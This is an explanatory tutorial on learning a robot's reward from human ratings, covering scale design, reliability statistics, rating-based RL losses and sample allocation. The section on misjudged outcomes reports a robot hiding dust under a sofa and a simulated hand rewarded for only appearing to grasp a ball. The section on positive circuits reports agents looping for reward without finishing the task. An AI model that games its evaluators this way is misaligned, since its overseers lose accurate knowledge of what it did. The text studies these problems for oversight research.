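A rating from 0 to 100 means little unless the user knows what 0 and 100 stand for, so the designer should describe both as particular outcomes and show the same descriptions every time. Otherwise the user's standards may drift as the robot improves, and they may give a session 70 in the first week but an equally good one 50 in the tenth. Kharyal and colleagues handle this drift by merging categories at the bottom and adding new ones at the top during training. That works when only the order of the categories matters, but averaging ratings requires each number to keep the same meaning.

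The bottom of the scale also has to be low enough, because if 0 means "a broken vase", the user can't rate a lost cat any lower. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, participants rated possible results of breast reconstruction from 0 to 100. The interviewer then added a card marked "death" and asked them to rate everything again. They could put death at 0, or put another card there and place death above it. The robot's user should likewise decide which outcome is worst.

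An experiment that Boutilier describes gives a further reason to hide the robot's report until the user has rated the session. Business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60% to 120% more than those with digits below. If an irrelevant number can raise bids that much, a report of a clean floor could easily raise the ratings in both clean cells.

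Wording can have a similar effect. Boutilier also cites Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described by the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Gamble questions about the cat should therefore use the same wording throughout, either "stays in" or "gets shut out".

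Finally, the user needs a way to decline to rate a session. White and colleagues point out that pairwise methods often demand a strict preference and so cannot use pairs that are too similar or impossible to compare. Ratings have a similar problem when the user has not seen enough to judge. If the user forgets to check the kitchen in one session out of five and enters 50 each time, a cell worth 80 will average 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. Offering "Could not judge" as an answer avoids this error. The record should still include the robot's report for those sessions, because if the user mostly declines after bad sessions, the remaining ratings will be too high.

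### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues' raters label short clips of a simulated robot, for example as "bad" or "good". A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the sum of these rewards (with later ones possibly discounted) is the clip's predicted return, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Call it R. Boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on divide that range into categories, and the predicted probability that the person chooses category i is

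Q(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)).

The category whose two boundaries contain R gets the highest probability, because the product in the exponent is negative only for that category. A larger k represents more consistent labelling. Training minimises the sum of −log Q for the categories the person chose.

With five equal categories and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.5 has a 62% chance of getting the middle label, 19% for each neighbour and 0.5% for each extreme. The loss is 0.48 if the person chose the middle label, 1.68 for a neighbour and 5.28 for an extreme, so the largest errors affect training most.

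The researchers set the boundaries so that the model puts as many clips in each category as the person did. This adapts the model to strict and lenient raters, but it also makes the width of a category depend partly on how many good and bad clips the person happened to see.

In tests with simulated raters, ratings in five or six categories trained a walking robot better than pairwise comparisons did. For a four-legged robot, two or three categories beat comparisons, and adding more categories made the results worse. White and colleagues then recruited 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons. With only two categories, ratings did about as well as comparisons or better. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. They found ratings less demanding but liked the two methods equally.

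This advantage is modest, comes from small groups, and may not carry over to other tasks. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites earlier tests on Atari games in which neither comparisons nor direct numerical targets consistently produced better agents.

A successor appeared in 2025. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, keep the category loss and add a second one. They turn each rating into a numerical target using a logarithm, and penalise the squared difference between the predicted return and that target. The combined loss is

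L = L₁/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L₂/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂,

where L₁ is the category loss and L₂ the squared error. The network learns λ₁ and λ₂ during training. A smaller λ gives its loss more weight, and the logarithms stop the network from escaping both losses by making the λs enormous.

The tests used 2,000 simulated ratings in each of six environments and involved no people. The new method consistently beat the old one and, with a suitable number of categories, even beat an agent trained on the environment's own reward. The example above shows that the old loss already penalised near misses less than distant ones. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' argument that the old loss ignored the fact that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, so the improvement may have another cause.

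Kharyal and colleagues found a different flaw in the 2023 loss. It pulls every clip in a category towards the same middle value, so the person's true reward function may not minimise the loss. Their replacement takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared gap between each clip's rank and its category. Eight people tested it, each using between 4 and 12 categories. Agents trained with the new loss learned faster and reached higher returns on both tasks.

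These methods use ordered labels well, but they don't estimate expected utility. Under the assumptions of Kharyal and colleagues' proof, every reward function that keeps the categories in order fits their data equally well, whatever the distances between categories. Wu and colleagues set the distances with a logarithm, but they chose it to keep training stable and didn't base it on measurements of the user's preferences.

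### The present moment or everything that follows

Some systems ask for a rating at every step instead of once per session. The user then has to know whether to rate only the present moment or everything they expect to follow.

Suppose the robot can spend one step driving to the kitchen and a second step cleaning it, or it can clean the hall at once and then stand still. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 80 and cleaning the hall is worth 100. A user who counts future benefits in each rating gives the drive 80, because the kitchen will soon be clean, and the cleaning another 80. The same user gives the hall plan 100 and then 0. If the robot adds up the ratings, the kitchen plan scores 160 and the hall plan 100, although the kitchen plan is worth only 80. Regan and Boutilier warned about this double counting.

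Ratings of the future are still usable. If V(t) is the rating of everything from step t onwards, it should equal the reward for step t plus V(t + 1). The reward for step t is therefore V(t) − V(t + 1). For the kitchen plan, this gives 80 − 80 = 0 for the drive and 80 − 0 = 80 for the cleaning. The subtraction works only if the robot goes on to do what the user expected.

The other solution is to have the robot take whichever action has the highest rating, without adding ratings together. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes this as learning with a discount factor of 0. An agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor once for each step of delay, so at 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 distant rewards count as much as immediate ones.

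### Where to put zero

Ratings of the present moment cause a different problem when the robot adds them up. Suppose the user rates each idle step 50 and each step of useful work 80. A robot that idles for ten steps collects 500, while one that finishes the job in two steps and stops collects only 160.

Subtracting a constant c from every rating changes these totals to 500 − 10c and 160 − 2c, so the useful robot has the higher total when c is more than 42.5. With c = 50, for example, its total is 60 and the other total is 0. Comparisons cannot determine the right constant because they identify only differences between rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

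A safer remedy is to count the same number of steps for both robots. If the user gives 80 to each of the eight remaining steps in a clean flat, the useful robot collects 800 and the other robot collects 500. Subtracting c from every rating now takes 10c from both totals, so the choice of zero no longer matters. It also doesn't matter in a task that never ends if the discount factor γ is below 1, because adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

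Knox and Stone found that people's feedback does cause this problem. In two earlier experiments, trainers watched an agent and rewarded or punished it as it learned. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight were generous even though their Tetris agents played very poorly, clearing fewer than ten lines a game.

Generous feedback can stop an agent from finishing its task. If a loop of actions earns positive reward overall, the agent can repeat it forever and keep earning reward, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits". Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

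The researchers tested this with 19 models of human reward from a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. Agents that never reached the goal generally collected more predicted human reward than agents that reached it.

The trainers in that data had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze, and tested five discount factors. The robot again succeeded less often as the factor rose. Most trainers with factors of 0.99 or 1 adapted by giving more punishment than reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

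The researchers then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could earn more reward. Far-sighted agents now did as well as short-sighted ones, except at a discount factor of exactly 1. They had also learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors.

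The repair was less effective when the robot planned mainly from squares near its current position, as agents in large environments usually must. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that unexplored squares, which started with a value of 0, looked worse than familiar ones that had already earned praise. Ratings from 0 to 100 would make this more likely, since none can be negative. Knox and Stone suggest starting the agent with an estimate of the average reward instead of 0, but they did not test this.

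## Checking how reliable the ratings are

Before the main trials, a small pilot can show how much of the variation in the user's ratings is error. Nobody can walk through the same cleaning session twice, because the flat will have changed by the next day. The designer therefore films every room after each session and shows people the films:

- Some films come up twice, several days apart, and nobody tells the user which ones.
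- Other people who live in the flat rate the same films separately.
- Half the raters watch the films in reverse order, to check whether a session looks better after a bad one.

A film doesn't show whether a floor is sticky, so the user should also rate a few of the sessions in person.

Researchers who collect ratings of AI systems run similar checks. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation in Nigerian languages, included five randomly chosen repeats in each survey. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to judge how similar two AI responses were, and showed them some pairs again much later with the order reversed. It also included "catch items", pairs of identical responses, to identify inattentive raters. The robot's equivalent would be a film of the outcome that defines 100 on the scale. A rater who gives that film 40 has misunderstood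 the scale or isn't paying attention.

### Statistics for the pilot

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the first and second ratings of the same situations. Suppose each rating is the utility U plus an error e, and the errors are unrelated to U and to each other. The two ratings then have only U in common, and their correlation is

reliability = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)).

With the variances given earlier for the robot's sessions (860 for utility and 25 for rating error), the reliability is 0.97. A reliability of 0.5 would mean the errors vary as much as the utilities, with a standard deviation of about 29 points.

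The reliability depends on which sessions are in the pilot. If every film showed a clean, unbroken flat with the cat indoors, all the utilities would be 90 and the reliability would be 0, even though the ratings were as accurate as before. The designer should therefore also report the typical error, which is the standard deviation of the differences between first and second ratings, divided by √2. The pilot also needs plenty of repeats. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9 with 10 repeats, and 0.2 to 0.7 with 40.

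The usual measure of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between situations:

ICC = V(situations) / (V(situations) + V(raters) + V(error)).

V(raters) measures how much people differ in their average rating. A second version of the ICC, called consistency, leaves out this term. If one person always rates 20 points higher than another, their consistency is 1 but their absolute agreement is only 860/(860 + 200), or 0.81. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports a similar gap between the two measures when comparing AI judges with human experts. On empathy and helpfulness, consistency was 0.73 to 0.91 and absolute agreement was 0.29 to 0.74, so the judges ranked systems much as the experts did but used different parts of the scale.

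A constant difference between raters is harmless if each person has their own reward table, but it can badly distort a shared one. For example, if the more generous person happened to rate most of the clean sessions, their generosity would look like a preference for clean floors.

When people sort situations into categories, some agreement is luck. Two people who each call 90% of sessions "good" at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

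kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two people agreed 85% of the time, kappa would be 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction to ordered scales and to surveys in which not everybody rates everything. Ouyang and colleagues trained language models on rankings by 40 contractors and reported 72–77% agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises their study for not correcting that figure for chance. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, the corrected figures are 0.44 to 0.54.

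The test-retest correlation misses a uniform drift in the user's standards, because subtracting 8 points from every rating in the second round leaves the correlation unchanged. The average change in the ratings of a fixed set of films does detect it. Suppose the user rates ten films in the first week and again in the tenth, and the average falls by 8 points. If each rating has an error of about 5 points, the standard error of that change is about 2.2, so the drift is almost certainly real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drift.

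To measure bias, the designer needs to compare the ratings with something else, such as the user's answers to gamble questions about a few of the sessions. The designer then calculates the average difference between the two separately for each cell, since generally generous ratings, like those from Knox and Stone's trainers, only move the zero point. An order effect is also a bias, and the designer can measure it as the difference in average rating between the two viewing orders.

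### How much averaging helps

Averaging k ratings of the same situation divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance of the utilities alone. If one rating has reliability ρ, the reliability of the average is

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging two gives 0.67, and reaching 0.9 takes nine ratings.

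Average ratings over many people can be very stable even if each person's ratings are not. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people rated 30 items from an earlier survey, and the items' average ratings in the two surveys correlated at 0.98. If each average covers 30 people, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that one person's ratings need a reliability of only about 0.62 to produce that correlation.

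For a reward table, though, rating new sessions is usually better than rating old ones again. In the clean, unbroken cell, the cat contributes a variance of 400 and rating error contributes 25. If the user rates one session four times, the average rating has a variance of 400 + 25/4, or about 406, around the cell's true mean. If the user rates four different sessions once each, the variance is 425/4, or about 106. Repeat ratings are useful for measuring the rating error, and a few dozen are enough for that.

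### What averaging leaves behind

Independent errors tend to cancel, but a shared bias is in every rating, so it is also in the average. If each rating is off by a shared amount b plus an independent error with variance σ², the average of k ratings has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/k.

If each rating has the same bias of 10 points and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20, the mean squared error is 500 for one rating, 200 for the average of four and 104 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more ratings cannot reduce it below 100, the square of the bias.

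Reliability statistics can't detect a shared bias, since people who make the same mistake agree with one another. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the bias either. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and a language model each assessed the same 50 research papers twice. The model's judgments were more consistent across the two rounds than the humans' were, but a model can reproduce the same systematic bias every time.

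When people want different things, averaging can also put first an outcome that none of them ranks first. Suppose one resident rates three outcomes 90, 60 and 0, and another rates them 0, 60 and 90. The averages are 45, 60 and 45, so the second outcome comes first. That may be a fair compromise, but the designer who averaged the ratings has made a decision about fairness. The average also assumes that 10 points mean as much to one resident as to the other. This may not hold when each person's scale runs from their own worst outcome to their own best.

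In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, after 90 minutes of training on the scales. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers class anything below 0.40 as poor. With all scales combined, it was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of three. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take averaging ratings from 11 psychiatrists.

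Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first psychiatrist had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average score for those 163 responses is 3, which neither of them would give. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it still wouldn't reflect any psychiatrist's opinion.

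The machine's report could cover part of this disagreement. The machine can check whether a response contains a reminder that it comes from an AI, and each psychiatrist can then have a separate table that includes that attribute.

### How reliable people's ratings have been

Single-rater reliability varies greatly between tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) and *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) both report human ratings used as a standard for AI judges. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling conversations.

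| Source | What people rated | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | 300 AI responses, nine raters | 0.967 (average correlation between two raters) |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | AI interpretations of what people had said | 0.49–0.55 (ICC) |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 AI responses on mental health, three raters | 0.09–0.30 (ICC) |
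| *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* | Simulated counselling, 15 raters | 0.03–0.26 (ICC) |

For the counselling conversations, averaging the ratings of all 15 experts raises an ICC of 0.20 to 0.79, but an ICC of 0.03 only to 0.30. Floors and vases are probably easier to judge than counselling, but reliability varies so widely that the designer has to measure it.

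All four results compare ratings from different people. Fewer studies check whether the same person gives the same rating again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the question.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 choices between two AI responses after three days, and they preferred the same response 51 times (68%). If people pick their real favourite in 80% of choices, independently each time, they will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so the result suggests that about one choice in five was not the person's real favourite. People chose the same response again in 74% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few choices that gap could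 be chance. The paper nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test its reward model.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one, it found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart.

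Some of these people may have had no opinion of the greeting but given a number because the form required one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish having no opinion from forming one on the spot, based on whatever one happens to notice. A user who doesn't care how the robot arranges the cushions will add noise to the averages, while a user who notices the cushions only when the floor is clean will add bias.

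The less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same pattern. Either way, removing inconsistent raters changes the average ratings as well as the noise, and the researchers leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

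Asking users to explain their ratings is a poor check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that a user wouldn't notice if the software attached a rating to the wrong session. It doesn't prove that people's choices were arbitrary, because they had little reason to distrust the page.

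The mistake might not show up in the trained model's accuracy either. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a set of pairwise comparisons, the resulting reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### When the user misjudges what happened

Suppose the robot sometimes pushes dust under the sofa, where the user doesn't look, and the user rates those sessions as if the floor were clean. Clean sessions are worth 80 and dusty ones are worth 50. If the robot hid dust in 30% of the sessions that looked clean, the true average for all the sessions that looked clean is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71, but their ratings average 80. Everyone who walks through the flat makes the same mistake, so the ratings agree and look reliable even though they are 9 points too high on average.

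*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball.

Lang and Forré propose to interpret each rating through what the rater believed. In their model, a situation has features, such as dust, and each feature has a value to the rater. The rating is

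rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value),

and the true utility is the same sum with the actual strengths. The model assumes that the designer knows both the actual and the believed strengths, but not the values. Each rating then gives one equation for the values.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking (r), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m), and Alice's ratings give the equations

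r + m = −3, n + m = 1, s + m = 0 and 3n + 2m = 4.

The second and fourth equations give n = 2 and m = −1, and the others then give r = −2 and s = 1. So Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough to predict Alice's rating of any story with known features. If the designer knew in advance that children value scariness and moral lessons equally but with opposite signs, three ratings would be enough.

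The method cannot recover the value of a feature that the rater never believed was present. For example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The flaw appears in none of the equations, so the ratings fit equally well whether the reviewer hates security flaws or loves them. An agent trained on the wrong solution could be rewarded for adding flaws. If the reviewer rates one more piece of code and notices a flaw in it, that rating shows which solution is right. The rating of the first flawed piece can stay in the data, because the designer knows what the reviewer believed about it.

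In general, the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible situation are a weighted sum of the features the user believed were present in the situations they rated. For a reward table, this means that the user must at some point believe they are looking at the situation each cell represents. The designer could move the sofa before a few of the ratings so that the user sees the dust.

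Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. The answers to the questions suggested earlier, such as whether the floor was clean, reveal some of what the robot's user believes. If the robot reports dust under the sofa but the user says the floor was clean, the rating is evidence of how the user values a clean floor, and the designer should not use it to estimate how the user values hidden dust.

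For more complex tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal features in place of the rater's. This would work if a linear formula could translate the AI's features into the rater's features and beliefs. A richer set of features can leave more ambiguity, so it may require more ratings. They did not test this theoretical proposal on people.

Beliefs about the future cause similar errors. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person prefers a path to the left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A designer who assumes the person knows how the grid works will conclude that the person likes the left-hand side.

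Marklund and Van Roy score a path as the rewards along it plus the person's estimate of what will follow, and learn the two parts separately. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the right rewards even if the person's beliefs are wrong. Rating finished sessions avoids most of the errors caused by wrong beliefs about what will follow, but a user who gives a wet floor a good rating may still be assuming that it will dry without stains.

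### How much weight to give one answer

Methods that learn from choices usually need an assumption about how often people make mistakes. With this assumption added, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))),

where r is the person's reward and β is the "rationality coefficient". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and a very large β means that they almost always choose the better option. Researchers often just set β to 1.

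Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β, a person's rationality level, instead of assuming a value. They tell people which rewards to pursue, ask for choices or demonstrations, and find the β that makes the responses most probable. In simulations with very noisy people, using the estimated β recovered rewards much better than assuming β = 1.

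Overestimating a person's rationality is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 2 units of reward. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the model gives that mistake a probability of 12%. With β set to 3, the probability is 0.25%, so a single such mistake almost rules out the person's true rewards. If the person never makes mistakes and β is set too low, their true rewards still fit the data best, and the designer is only less certain than necessary.

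Estimating β also reduced the damage from some systematic biases. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, modeling the actual bias often worked much better.

The researchers also tested seven real people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The sample is very small, although the result fits the simulations.

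For ratings, the error variance from the pilot serves the same purpose as β, and the designer can measure it from repeat ratings without knowing the true rewards. The designer needs it to combine raters who want the same things but differ in accuracy, though not to take a plain average. If one person's errors are typically 5 points and another's are 20, the best weighted average gives the first person's rating 16 times as much weight.

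### Changing the people instead of the model

The designer can also try to make people's answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared pairs of short paths. Some learning methods assume that people choose the path with the higher score so far ("partial return"). Others assume that people choose the path closer to the best possible play (the one with less "regret"). A path that picks up a coin but heads away from the destination may have a higher score than the other path but also more regret.

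The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other:

- They displayed each path's score or regret next to it. About 40 people saw each version, and their choices fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's did.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. With ten people per group, this also worked for both models. When people then moved to a different game, the training carried over for score but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring.
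- They changed the question, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards score. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

The rewards learned from the steered choices also produced better play in most cases. The main exception was the group that learned to calculate scores, whose choices led to comparatively poor play.

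Such methods may shape people's answers as well as measure them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the game's rewards beforehand, so they could check whether steering people's answers brought the learned rewards closer to the game's actual rewards. A designer can't make that check with a real user, because the user's actual rewards are what the designer is trying to find out. If training makes the ratings more consistent, the user may be expressing the same preferences more clearly or may have adopted the designer's preferences.

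Steering can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path would probably lead. The only significant shift was towards regret, which a different question was supposed to encourage.

Teaching people how to use the scale is safer than teaching them what to value. For example, the user could first practise on an invented household whose preferences the designer spells out, and get feedback on those ratings. Practice ratings have known right answers, so they would also reveal bias. The user can rate a few films of their own flat before and after the practice, so that the designer can compare the two sets of ratings. If the errors shrink but the cell averages keep the same order and spacing, the training has probably improved the measurement. If the averages move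 relative to one another, the designer should ask the user why before trusting either set.

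## Running the trials and filling in the table

For each cell, a program needs to keep a count of the ratings, their running average and one more number from which it can calculate their spread:

```
for each cell x:
    count[x] = 0, mean[x] = 0, squares[x] = 0, declined[x] = 0

for each trial:
    rating = the user's rating of the situation
    x      = the machine's report on the same situation
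    if the user could not judge:
        declined[x] = declined[x] + 1
    else:
        count[x]   = count[x] + 1
        gap        = rating - mean[x]
        mean[x]    = mean[x] + gap / count[x]
        squares[x] = squares[x] + gap * (rating - mean[x])

for each cell x with at least two ratings:
    spread[x]         = sqrt(squares[x] / (count[x] - 1))
    standard_error[x] = spread[x] / sqrt(count[x])
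```

Suppose the first five ratings in the clean, unbroken cell are 90, 85, 95, 90 and 40. The running average after each of the first four is 90, 87.5, 90 and 90. The user gives the fifth rating after coming home to find the cat outside, and it lowers the average to 80.

The designer should keep every pair and a log of what the robot did, even though the program could now discard the five ratings. Adding an attribute later means sorting the old ratings into new cells, which is impossible if only the averages were saved.

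### The margin of error in one cell

The five ratings differ from their mean by 10, 5, 15, 10 and −40. The squares of these differences add up to 2,050. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of ratings, gives a variance of 512.5 and a standard deviation of about 22.6. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average of five ratings and the cell's true mean, is 22.6/√5, or about 10.1.

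An average of many ratings falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. For a margin of 5 points, the cell therefore needs

n = (1.96 × 22.64 / 5)² = 78.8,

or 79 ratings, if 22.6 is the right spread.

Five ratings are a poor basis for that number. The robot shuts the cat out in one in five of these sessions, so a sample of five would contain no such session a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The ratings would then differ by only about 5 points, and the formula would give 4. The first two ratings above have a standard deviation of 3.5, for which the formula gives 2. A designer who recalculated after each rating would therefore have stopped there, with an average of 87.5. Setting a minimum number of ratings in advance guards against stopping too early. A sample of thirty would contain no session with the cat shut out only about once in 800 attempts.

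Hoeffding's inequality avoids estimating the spread at all. It assumes only that the ratings are independent and lie between 0 and 100. The probability that the average of n ratings is off by t points or more is then at most

2 exp(−2nt² / 100²).

Setting t to 5 and the probability to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 ratings. The number is large because the inequality has to cover every possible user, including one who gives only 0s and 100s. The true variance in the robot's cell is 425, so 66 ratings would be enough.

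Both calculations assume that the ratings are independent. If the user rates ten films in one evening after a bad day at work, the ratings share an error and provide less information than ten independent ratings would.

### Rare and empty cells

One in ten of the robot's sessions ends with a clean floor and something broken. Collecting 79 ratings for that cell would take about 790 sessions, or more than two years at one a day. Some cells will get no ratings. A combination that occurs in 1% of sessions has a 37% chance of never appearing in the first 100 sessions.

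An empty cell still needs a reward before training starts. The program's starting value of 0 would make the agent avoid the cell as if it were the worst outcome, and a value of 100 would attract the agent to it. A common solution is shrinkage, which pulls each average towards a prior mean, the designer's best guess before seeing any ratings from that cell:

estimate = (k × prior mean + n × cell average) / (k + n).

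Here n is the number of ratings in the cell, and k is the variance of ratings within a cell divided by the variance of the true means across cells. Suppose those variances are 400 and 200 in some large table, and the prior mean is 50. Then k = 2, so the prior counts as much as two ratings of 50:

| Ratings in the cell | Their average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 37 |
| 8 | 10 | 18 |
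| 98 | 10 | 11 |

Shrinkage reduces the typical error across the table, but it is dangerous for rare disasters. If the robot leaves the front door open once and the user rates that session 0, the shrunken estimate is 33, and the trained agent will be too willing to leave the door open. A more specific prior mean helps, such as the average of similar cells, other users' average for the same cell, or this user's answer to a gamble question about an open door. A fitted function uses data from similar cells more systematically.

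### Dividing a fixed number of ratings

Ratings take up the user's time, but collecting the robot's reports takes almost no effort, so the robot can report on every session and the designer can use the reports to decide which sessions to ask about. Selecting sessions this way doesn't bias the averages, because each average covers only sessions with the same report, but letting the user rate whichever sessions annoyed them would. The designer should also add some requests at random so that the user can't guess the selection rule. If requests came only after breakages, the user could infer part of the report from each request.

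To get the same margin of error in every cell, the designer should divide the ratings in proportion to the cells' variances. In the robot's table, the clean, unbroken cell has a variance of 425 and the others each have a variance of 25, so the clean, unbroken cell needs 17 times as many ratings as each of the others.

The division changes if the aim is to choose between two policies, such as the fast and slower ones described earlier. Write a, b and c for the means of the clean and unbroken, dirty and unbroken, and clean but broken cells. Weighting each mean by the difference in how often the two policies reach that cell gives the fast policy's advantage:

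(0.7 − 0.6)a + (0.1 − 0.4)b + (0.2 − 0)c = 0.1a − 0.3b + 0.2c.

Neither policy ever ends dirty and broken, so ratings in that cell don't help choose between them. The error in the advantage is smallest when each cell's share of the ratings is proportional to the absolute value of its coefficient times its standard deviation. Out of 100 ratings, that puts 45 in the clean, unbroken cell, 33 in the dirty, unbroken one and 22 in the clean, broken one. The standard error of the advantage is then 0.46 points, compared with 0.55 if all four cells get 25 ratings. This reduction is fairly small, but it grows with the number of cells that don't affect the choice.

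*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses a similar idea to find the best of several language models with few human judgments. At each step, the method chooses a query on which the leading candidates give different responses, has a person annotate it, and updates the probability that each model is the best. A query that the leading models answer similarly would probably not show which of them is best.

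### Which situations the averages describe

Let s stand for a complete situation, including everything the report leaves out, and let P(s) be the probability that the sampling policy produces it. By Bayes' rule, the share of situation s among all the sessions with report x is

P(s | x) = P(s) P(x | s) / P(x),

where P(x | s) is the probability that the robot gives report x in situation s. If rating errors average out, the cell average approaches the utility of each situation weighted by its share:

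r(x) = Σ P(s | x) U(s), summed over all situations s.

The utilities U(s) depend only on the user, but the weights depend on P(s) and therefore on what the robot did during the trials. The clean, unbroken cell has a mean of 80 because the robot shut the cat out one time in five. For the same user, the mean would be 65 if the robot had shut the cat out half the time, and 90 if it had never done so. The table therefore describes the mix of situations that the sampling policy produced.

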